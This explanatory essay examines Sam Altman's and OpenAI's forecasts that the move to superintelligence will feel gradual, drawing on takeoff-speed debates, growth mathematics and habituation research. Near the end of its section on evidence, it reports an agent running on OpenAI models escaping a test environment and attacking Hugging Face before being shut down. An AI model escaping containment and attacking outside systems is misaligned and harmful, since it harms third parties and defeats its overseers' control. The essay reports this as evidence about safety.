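# Predictions by AI Leaders That the Transition to Superintelligence Will Feel Gradual and Normal

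## What the leaders predict

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have forecast what its arrival will be like for everyone else. The best-known forecast, the gradual-transition prediction, comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman expects science and technology to speed up enormously, but he expects most people to experience this as a series of manageable steps, with daily life much as before.

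The prediction that the transition will feel gradual and normal appears mainly in two texts. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his blog, Altman wrote that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Five months later, his company, OpenAI, predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI would progress rapidly over the next few years but day-to-day life would still feel "surprisingly constant".

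### The vocabulary

Both texts depend on terms that people in the field use loosely. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but how much more depends on who is speaking. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, a much lower bar than far exceeding them at nearly everything. The definition affects forecasts of how superintelligence will feel, because under a loose enough one it arrives early, while the world still looks familiar.

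A singularity is a supposed period in which AI drives change so fast that the future becomes hard to predict. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with a 2005 book. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, which begins while daily life still seems normal.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a slow takeoff would last roughly decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces these values. The pace might depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more, and on diffusion, the spread of a technology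 from its invention into ordinary use.

### The argument of "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman wrote in mid-2025 that the takeoff had started and that humanity had passed the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He also remarked on how ordinary everything still looked. Robots did not walk the streets, most people did not talk to AI all day, and diseases still killed. Yet he said AI systems already surpassed people in many ways, and he thought the least likely part of the work was over, namely the scientific insights that had produced OpenAI models such as GPT-4 and o3. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to reach novel insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots able to do physical tasks might follow in 2027.

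He writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families, make things, play games and swim in lakes. But he thinks the decade will probably differ wildly from any earlier time in other very important ways, because intelligence and energy, whose scarcity has long limited human progress, will become abundant. The gradual-transition prediction includes both statements. Without the second, it would be a forecast that AI will disappoint.

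The leaders' predictions share the claim that amazement at AI fades. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon began to ask when it would write a beautiful novel. Once it could make a medical diagnosis, they asked when it would find cures, and once it could write a small working program, they asked when it would build a whole company. Altman describes this as the general pattern of a singularity: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum that everyone expects).

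Meanwhile, Altman expects the technology to accelerate, and he names several self-reinforcing loops. Scientists were already telling him and his colleagues that AI had made them two or three times as productive. AI also speeds up research on AI, and he considers what would follow if a decade of research took a year, or a month. He calls the present state a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, since no system yet rewrites its own code unaided. In another loop, the value that AI creates pays for more computing infrastructure, which runs more powerful AI. Robots might create a third, if the first million could run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots. As data centers automate their own production, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity.

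Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything, including change this fast. He expects the social contract to change gradually, through small steps that people will recognize as a big change only when they look back after a few decades. He cites the way work changed after the industrial revolution as a precedent. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he suggests, would see many of today's jobs as fake, as games that well-fed people play to pass the time. He hopes that jobs in the far future will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people who do them. He also thinks people will keep a lasting advantage over machines because humans care about other humans and do not care much about machines.

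Sam Altman expects the experience to be impressive but manageable. He describes technological progress as an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He asks readers to compare how extraordinary it would have sounded in 2020 that something close to AGI would exist by 2025 with what those five years were actually like.

The essay is less reassuring than its title. Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will go away and calls this very hard, though he expects the world to grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also concedes that a small misalignment, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. He treats safety as unsolved, and his path forward starts with solving the alignment problem, which he defines as being able to guarantee that AI systems learn and act on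 what people collectively want over the long term. Only then would the world make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which serves a person's short-term preferences so well that it overrides the long-term ones. Even on the good path, he expects some things to "go really wrong". He closes with the wish that humanity will pass through superintelligence smoothly and uneventfully.

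### The company's version

OpenAI begins its November post with the Turing test, popularly understood as a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. People had discussed it for decades, and passing it seemed impossibly distant, then suddenly near. After computers passed it, many at OpenAI found it strange how much daily life carried on.

The company then describes rapid progress in AI. In a few years, AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to ones that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to do tasks that take days or weeks soon. It estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about fortyfold a year. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident that it would make more significant ones from 2028. It called the gap between what AI could do and what most people did with it "immense".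 OpenAI explained its prediction about daily life by saying that the way people live has a lot of inertia, even when they get much better tools.

OpenAI also concedes that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways and that the basic socioeconomic contract may have to change. It considers the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and holds that nobody should deploy such systems without a robust way to align and control them. Ten months later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report on using AI to speed up its own research, the company acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

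### Four supporting claims

The two texts together give four reasons to expect a manageable transition. Any one of these reasons could be wrong even if the others were right.

The claim that progress follows one smooth curve is about the technology. It means that no step will be far out of proportion to the steps before it, however high the curve eventually climbs.

The claim that people get used to things is about psychology. It can be true even if changes are large and sudden, as long as the surprise wears off quickly. The usual word for this fading is habituation.

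The claim that the way people live has inertia means that habits, firms and institutions change slowly even when better tools exist. Altman has since put more weight on this claim. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes him in August 2026 as saying he underestimated the economy's inertia, which he now thinks will make the transition "smoother and slower".

The prediction that what matters most will stay the same is about what makes a good life, such as loving one's family and swimming in lakes. It could be true even if employment and government changed beyond recognition.

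Habituation and inertia are the easiest two to confuse, because both leave people feeling that little has happened. Habituation means that people have experienced a change and got used to it, whereas inertia keeps the change from reaching them. In the 2025 essay, Altman expected people to adopt new tools quickly, but by August 2026 he was grateful that they had not. Both views support a calm forecast, but for different reasons, so evidence of slow adoption is not evidence that people adapt well.

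The prediction of a smooth curve is the only one of the four that describes AI itself. A person could instead expect AI to leap ahead in a single year and still think that most people's daily lives would look the same for some time afterwards.

### Three conclusions

The word "gentle" can mean at least three things: that the transition will feel gradual, that AI's abilities and their effects on the world will actually change gradually, or that the transition will be safe, meaning that people come through it without catastrophic harm and still in charge of their own affairs. Altman predicts the feeling fairly directly, with a "probably". His smooth curve also commits him to some version of real gradualness, though an odd one. If the takeoff had begun by 2025 and reaches superintelligence in the 2030s, it takes something like a decade, which is near the border between moderate and slow on Bostrom's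 scale. He does not predict safety, but lists it as work to be done.

Leaded gasoline shows that a change can be gradual and feel like nothing, yet do enormous harm. Americans burned it in their cars for much of the twentieth century, and children took in the lead. The exposure built up over decades, and hardly anyone felt it. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure lowered the IQ of the living US population by about 824 million points in total. That averages between two and three points a person, too little for a parent to notice in any one child.

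By OpenAI's account, AI passed the Turing test suddenly, yet few people felt it and no great harm followed. If so, a change can feel continuous and do little harm without being slow. A gradual change can also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI improves steadily for years but has no major effect on output until it is close to transforming everything. People who follow the technology would see that coming, but most others would experience it all at once.

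Because the conclusions are separate, different observations would count against each.

The forecast that the transition will feel gradual would fail if large numbers of people, asked at the time, reported that AI had overturned their work or home life within a year or so. If the curve of progress always looks flat in hindsight, as Altman holds, memories collected a decade later will support his forecast whatever happened. The test also has to be stricter than whether people still love their families and swim in lakes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people did all of those things in 1000 BCE, so hardly anything short of human extinction could prove the forecast wrong by that standard. A better test would be how people spend their working hours and whether anyone still pays them for that work.

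In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether a takeoff is gradual. He would call it slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling would be very unusual, and would count against the claim that the transition will be gradual. AI Impacts applied the general form of the test to historical estimates, looking for times when the world economy doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or fewer. The group found two apparent cases around the beginnings of agriculture, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

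Many people would find even a "slow" takeoff that passes this test dizzying. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes more than 23 years.

Economic output may also respond late, as the LessWrong post describes, so the claim needs a second test that measures AI directly. This test could use the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to think about systems that could do work that would take a person centuries. If AI went from tasks of weeks to tasks of centuries in a few months, its progress would not have been smooth, regardless of economic growth that year.

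Severe and lasting harm from AI would be evidence that the transition was unsafe, whether it happened quickly or slowly, and so would an irreversible loss of human control. Public calm is not evidence either way, since drivers were calm about leaded gasoline while it was harming people. Judging safety requires checking whether people can still correct or stop the systems they rely on. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. A similar escape that OpenAI could not stop would be strong evidence against a safe transition, as would a slower change that left nobody with the authority to try to stop the systems.

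## The idea that a singularity looks smooth from the inside

"One smooth curve" is an odd phrase for an essay about a singularity, because the people who first wrote about the idea expected a break. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

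In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman machines to outpace people as dramatically as people outpace other animals. Animals can solve new problems only about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. From the human point of view, he wrote, the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye". He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

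Yet Vinge based his prediction of a break largely on the remarkably steady improvement of computer hardware over decades. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In his account, smooth progress carries technology up to a threshold, and beyond it a much faster process takes over. He also expected the idea of the singularity to gradually become commonplace beforehand, though the event might still come as a great surprise.

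### Kurzweil's continuous singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. Mathematically, he wrote, it has "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates become extraordinarily large but stay finite. It would look like a rupture only from today's limited viewpoint, so the "unmistakable break" that Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to him is only apparent.

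Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and become far more intelligent, which would let them follow what was happening. He said that unenhanced humans would clearly be unable, at some point, to think fast enough to keep up. So his singularity would look smooth from the inside only to people who had merged with the machines.

He also explained why people would fail to see it coming. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people assume that the current pace will continue. In his parable, a man stays home to guard his lake from lily pads that double in number every few days. After months, they still cover less than 1 percent of the water, so he goes on vacation. He comes back a few weeks later, after seven more doublings at the same rate, to find the lake covered and his fish dead.

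The closest forerunner of Altman's sentence is *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly argued that an exponential always seems about to shoot upward, wherever the observer stands. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, he would have found a singularity due that year. Kelly also argued that people cannot perceive such a transition from within it. He told a joke about cavemen around a fire, one of whom realizes that they are all using words but cannot get the others to see what he means. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new slowly developed.

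Kelly's examples are weaker than his mathematics. Language and writing presumably took many generations to develop, so any one person would have seen very little of the change. The examples are good evidence that people can miss a slow transition, but they don't show whether people would miss one that takes ten years.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences vary. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart. His argument seems right, and if so, we can't safely infer a calm future from a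 calm past on the same curve.

### Accelerations that have already happened

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that three exponentials fit estimates of world economic output over the past two million years well. In the hunting era, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Under farming it doubled about every 900 years, and in the model's industrial mode it doubles about every six years. The actual economy had been doubling about every fifteen years, which he took as a sign that the industrial transition was still under way. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labor. The shift to industry was smoother, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

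Hanson calculated that if another transition followed the same pattern, output would eventually double about every two weeks. He worked through a case in which a transition of the gentler, industrial kind began in 2041. In the first noticeable year, the growth rate would rise by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 5 percent to 5.3 percent. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

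This forecast rests on very few past transitions, and Hanson tested its reliability. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model predicts timing less well than growth rates. The example is still useful to someone who doubts the forecast, because it contains no jump.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, suggested that the singularity had already happened. It was the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. It had the features that people expect of a singularity, including unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, and vast, inhuman systems for processing information (markets and bureaucracies). Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion",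 but it is the best historical case for Altman's view, because people who lived through the industrial revolution went on loving their families and playing games.

Industrialization was also an upheaval that a smooth chart can hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents British GDP as a smooth exponential with no visible revolution. Yet the economic historian Brad DeLong, who took up Shalizi's idea, finds that working life has become almost unrecognizable even in the oldest professions. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past technological transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made the disruption governable. People had generations to build those institutions during industrialization.

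### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano (2018) applied the idea of continuous change to AI in "Takeoff speeds", arguing that weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest ones exist. He thought a slightly worse AGI would be easier to build and have almost as big an impact. He thought this kind of argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best objection he knew was that humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically but are vastly more powerful. He found the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make each AI system as useful as possible.

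Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, agreed that every breakthrough has a precursor but denied that the precursor must have a proportionate effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these did not just fly 80 percent slower. He wrote that physics is continuous but doesn't always produce things that "look smooth to a human brain". He expected ordinary economic growth until an abrupt end.

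Altman's position is unusual because it combines the gradual progress that Christiano expected with the normal-looking world that Yudkowsky expected. Christiano thought AGI would arrive in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while Yudkowsky thought the world would look fairly normal beforehand because the decisive change would be sudden. Gradual progress is compatible with a normal-looking world only if something keeps weaker AI systems from having the effects that Christiano expected, or if people hardly notice those effects.

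### What Altman keeps and drops

Like Good, Altman expects AI to speed up research on AI. He shares Kurzweil's view that the change will be continuous and partly shares his expectation that people will merge with machines. He writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that "the merge happens slowly", and he expects at least some people to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. He still sees the singularity as partly unpredictable, since he finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035.

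Altman drops Kurzweil's condition that people must merge with the machines to keep up. In his essay, many people choose to live much as they do now, and the change still feels manageable. He also drops Vinge's threshold, after which a different and much faster process takes over.

Altman opens the essay with an event horizon, an image Kurzweil also used. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said the singularity metaphor refers to the horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinite density. The image fits the prediction of a gradual transition better than the hope of a safe one. According to general relativity, a person falling through the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at that moment but could never come back.

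Altman's statements about speed are less settled. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outside observers of OpenAI, notes that he usually speaks of a "slow" takeoff without adding "continuous". A slow takeoff takes a long time, while a continuous one has no jumps. In his sentence about the curve, Altman promises only that there will be no jumps. Elsewhere in the essay containing that sentence, he suggests that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next. Such progress could follow a smooth curve, but few people would call it slow.

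### Why every point on an exponential looks the same

Altman's remark that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind is correct for exponential growth. A quantity that grows exponentially has the size x(t) = x₀e^(rt) at time t, where x₀ is its starting size and r is its growth rate. To see how much it grows over the next s years, divide its later size by its present one:

x(t + s) / x(t) = e^(r(t + s)) / e^(rt) = e^(rs)

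The answer doesn't depend on the time t. If AI's capability doubles every year, then at any date it is about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten years later, so people can't tell from these ratios how far along the curve they are.

An exponential has no "knee", the point at which Kurzweil said growth becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. The apparent bend depends on where the graph ends. On a ten-year chart of yearly doubling, the line stays in the bottom tenth until about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge. If the chart is extended to twenty years, the line stays there until about 3.3 years before the new edge, and the old bend looks flat. Kurzweil's Arpanet example can be explained without a knee, as long as further doublings matter more to people once technology passes a certain level.

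But an exponential curve looks flat behind and vertical ahead whatever its growth rate. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year and so doubles in about 70 years. On a chart that covers seven centuries, the balance has the same shape. Altman's description fits this account as well as it fits AI, so it can't be used to judge whether AI's growth is a cause for concern.

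### Smooth growth that reaches infinity

On an exponential, the growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, it rises in proportion to the quantity itself:

dx/dt = ax²

Here a is a constant. Machines that design better machines might produce growth like this. The blog post *Better word than "singularity"* describes a scenario in which computers double in speed every two years while people, or machines no faster than people, design them. Once the faster computers take over the designing, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

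Solving the equation gives

x = 1 / (a(T − t))

where T is the date at which x becomes infinite. For x to double, the time left until T has to halve. With eight years left, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that takes two, and the next takes one. Each doubling takes half as long as the last.

This curve has no jump or kink before T, and from any point on it the past looks flat and the future steep, so Altman's description fits it too. To tell it from an exponential, people would have to measure several doubling times in a row and check whether they were getting shorter. Kurzweil thought they were getting shorter in computing, where he believed the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. Such a curve accelerates much faster than an ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity.

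No real quantity reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date. Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output, and it became infinite in 2004. Its average error was 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his growth modes.

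Felten doubted that much grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the Princeton CITP post, Christiano answered that human output had done so over the long run, and that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says modern growth could be either the latest part of one continuous acceleration or a new growth mode.

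Hyperbolic growth also needs special conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in models where AI replaces all human labor, the outcome depends on the returns to additional capital. If they increase, output accelerates toward infinity, but if they diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down. Similarly, when AI improves AI, much depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

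Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used in his book, goes further and argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. He may well be right about the long run, but an S-curve can be very steep in the middle, and hyperbolic growth can cause trouble even if it is brief. Three halvings are enough to reduce a doubling time from four years to six months.

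### Smooth and too fast to follow

Suppose a worker loses a job to AI and needs four years to retrain. In that time, AI's capability grows 16-fold if it doubles every year, and about 65,000-fold if it doubles every three months.

These numbers are easier to interpret if capability is measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks in the new occupation when the worker starts retraining. By the time the worker finishes, it can do two-day tasks at the slower rate, or tasks that would take a person more than thirty years of full-time work at the faster rate. The worker might still find a job in the first case, but the training seems unlikely to help in the second.

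On a hyperbola, the growth in capability during the worker's four years of retraining depends on when the worker starts. With forty years left until T, capability grows by 11 percent. With eight years left it doubles, and with five it grows fivefold. With less than four years left, the curve reaches infinity before the worker finishes. A shorter course would only postpone the problem, because the time left eventually falls below any fixed retraining period.

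All of these curves are smooth, and they would stay smooth if everything on them happened a hundred times faster. People would still need four years to retrain, however, and they are affected by how many doublings take place while they adjust. A smooth curve can include any number of doublings in that time, so its smoothness doesn't show how fast AI is moving relative to people.

Altman could reply that the time people need to adapt is not fixed. He expects them to adopt new tools quickly, and AI might teach the worker a new occupation in one year. If people adapted faster in proportion to AI's progress, they would never fall further behind. But some periods would be very hard to shorten. Children take about eighteen years to grow up, and people take out thirty-year mortgages counting on keeping their jobs.

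Smooth progress would at least give people some warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that if progress has no jumps, people will meet weaker systems before dangerous ones and can study them. But how much warning they get depends on speed. If AI has to improve a thousandfold between the first system that alarms people and the first that could do catastrophic harm, its capability has to double about ten times. That would give people ten years to act if capability doubled every year, and two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

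Even a slow takeoff, by the standard definition, can be fast. Christiano's test requires output to double over four years before it doubles in any single year, and a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* says that output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, which means it doubles every 35 years. The French AI safety center CeSIA reports that Christiano compares a slow takeoff to an industrial revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about a century, this one would take one to ten years.

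For this reason, the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with Mount Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, since no spot on it is much higher or lower than the spot a millimeter away, but nobody would want to ski down it.

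Hyperbolic growth would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Output would double between eight and four years before T, when the curve reaches infinity, and would not double within a single year until the last two years. Economists could call the takeoff slow once the four-year doubling ended, with four years left before T.

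## How people get used to new AI abilities

Even smooth progress can be uncomfortably fast, so the forecast of a manageable transition also depends on how people react. Altman expects their amazement to keep fading, a process known as habituation. A new ability surprises people when it exceeds what they thought a machine could do. Once they have used it for a while, or heard about it often enough, they come to expect it and judge the next ability against that higher baseline. Their surprise therefore depends on the size of the latest step rather than on how far the technology has come overall.

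Most of the careful measurements of habituation come from research on other subjects, such as weather, marriage and unemployment, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. The evidence from AI is closer to anecdote, and the best-known anecdote is about the Turing test.

### The Turing test

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, points out that this figure was only a forecast. People often treat it as the pass mark.

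The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen repeatedly tested language models as the models improved. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for real people. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 22 percent in both studies.

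*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder design. Its 284 participants played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges would pick a perfect imitation about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and in 36 percent without the persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona instructions, in 56 percent.

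Researchers who set up the test differently got different results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the participants in the studies with the strongest results were in the United States and chatted in English, but it also reports that a model passed in Finnish, a language with far less text for models to learn from.

In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that the milestone "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. This sounds like people getting used to a new ability, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI also wrote that not much about the world changed, so people may have had little to get used to.

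The other is that people had stopped thinking the test was important, perhaps with good reason. The 2024 study found that style and social and emotional cues did more to make a player seem human than conventional intelligence did. PsyPost quotes Bergen as saying that the test began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but that raw brainpower is no longer the issue because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. Someone who is unimpressed by the result for this reason has changed their mind about the test, which is different from getting used to what AI can do.

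### Intelligence as whatever machines can't do

People were redefining intelligence long before chatbots. In *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his saying "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" to about 1970. People usually misquote it as a definition of artificial intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

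Chess is the usual example. People long saw skill at chess as a mark of intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the computer had won by brute force. They had a point. Before computers played chess well, it was reasonable to think that only a generally intelligent player could beat a champion, but Deep Blue did it without general intelligence.

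The habit of dismissing AI's achievements could still make the transition to superintelligence feel gradual. If people decide after each success that the task never required real intelligence, they may not recognize superintelligence when it arrives. AI systems could surpass them at one task after another, and each time people would think the remaining tasks were the ones that count.

### Getting used to AI, or not having felt it

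In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it was crazy how normal the slow takeoff felt, and that he would have expected investing 1 percent of GDP in AI to feel like a bigger deal. His guest, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence, replied that people get used to things pretty fast. But he added that the investment was abstract, because people read in the news that a company has announced an enormous sum and don't feel it in any other way.

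Patel suggested that the average person would still notice little difference "even into the singularity". Sutskever disagreed. He expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy, and he thought people would feel its impact very strongly.

When Patel asked when this would happen, Sutskever did not give a date but said it was puzzling that the models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. For example, when a programmer asked a model to fix a bug, it might introduce a second one and then, when told about it, bring back the first.

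Sutskever's point that AI feels abstract seems more important than his point that people get used to it. If people are calm mainly because they read about AI in the news but it hasn't affected their own lives, their calm so far is poor evidence of how they will react when it changes their jobs.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Climate research provides a better measure of how expectations reset, because the temperature changes whether or not anyone pays attention. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of tweets about the weather in each county each week with the local temperature that week and over the previous fifteen years.

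People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But when the same unusual temperatures returned year after year, the extra tweets disappeared after about five years. This pattern fits the idea that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

The researchers then asked whether people had adapted to the temperatures or only stopped talking about them. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made those tweets more negative, and the effect was just as strong after five to ten years of exposure, even though people no longer found the temperatures remarkable.

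A moving baseline can hide a very large change. In the researchers' model, the temperature that people expect in year t is a weighted average of past temperatures T:

B(t) = w₂T(t − 2) + w₃T(t − 3) + ... + w₈T(t − 8)

The weights w add up to one. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare the weather with a baseline that is on average four years old. Each year then seems 4 × 0.05 = 0.2°C warmer than normal. After 80 years the town is 4°C warmer than at the start, but the weather still seems only 0.2°C warmer than normal. When Moore and colleagues applied their model to high-emissions climate projections, they found that about a quarter of the years this century would be cooler than people expect.

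If people react to AI as they do to weather, a decline in astonished posts about chatbots will not show that they have adapted to its effects on them. However, the study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and her colleagues thought that storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to get used to. Losing a job to AI may be more like one of these disasters than a small change in average temperature.

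### The same trend as a slope or a switch

Whether people notice a gradual change also depends on how it is presented to them. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trend seems larger when people see it as either-or facts, such as whether a lake froze. The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where a student found that residents felt the loss of ice skating on the local lake, which had stopped freezing over.

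*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes the basic experiment, in which participants saw a fictional town's history as a chart either of winter temperatures or of whether the lake froze each year. Both charts had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures.

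Across experiments with 799 people, the lake group rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group, a moderate effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw either-or data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, though the underlying trend contained none, and they agreed more about when the shift had happened.

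These were reactions to charts, and people experience AI in other ways. But the finding suggests that the same progress could feel gradual or abrupt depending on where people encounter it. The length of the tasks that AI can complete rises gradually, like a temperature, but a worker either has a job or doesn't. A translator who loses clients one by one may mainly remember the month when the last one left.

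People took it calmly when a machine passed the Turing test, even though that was also an either-or milestone. This may be because nobody lost anything, whereas people in Princeton lost the chance to skate.

### Losses that people don't get used to

Altman's examples of AI abilities that stop amazing people are all benefits, such as writing a beautiful paragraph or making a medical diagnosis. Research on life events suggests that people adapt less well to losing their jobs.

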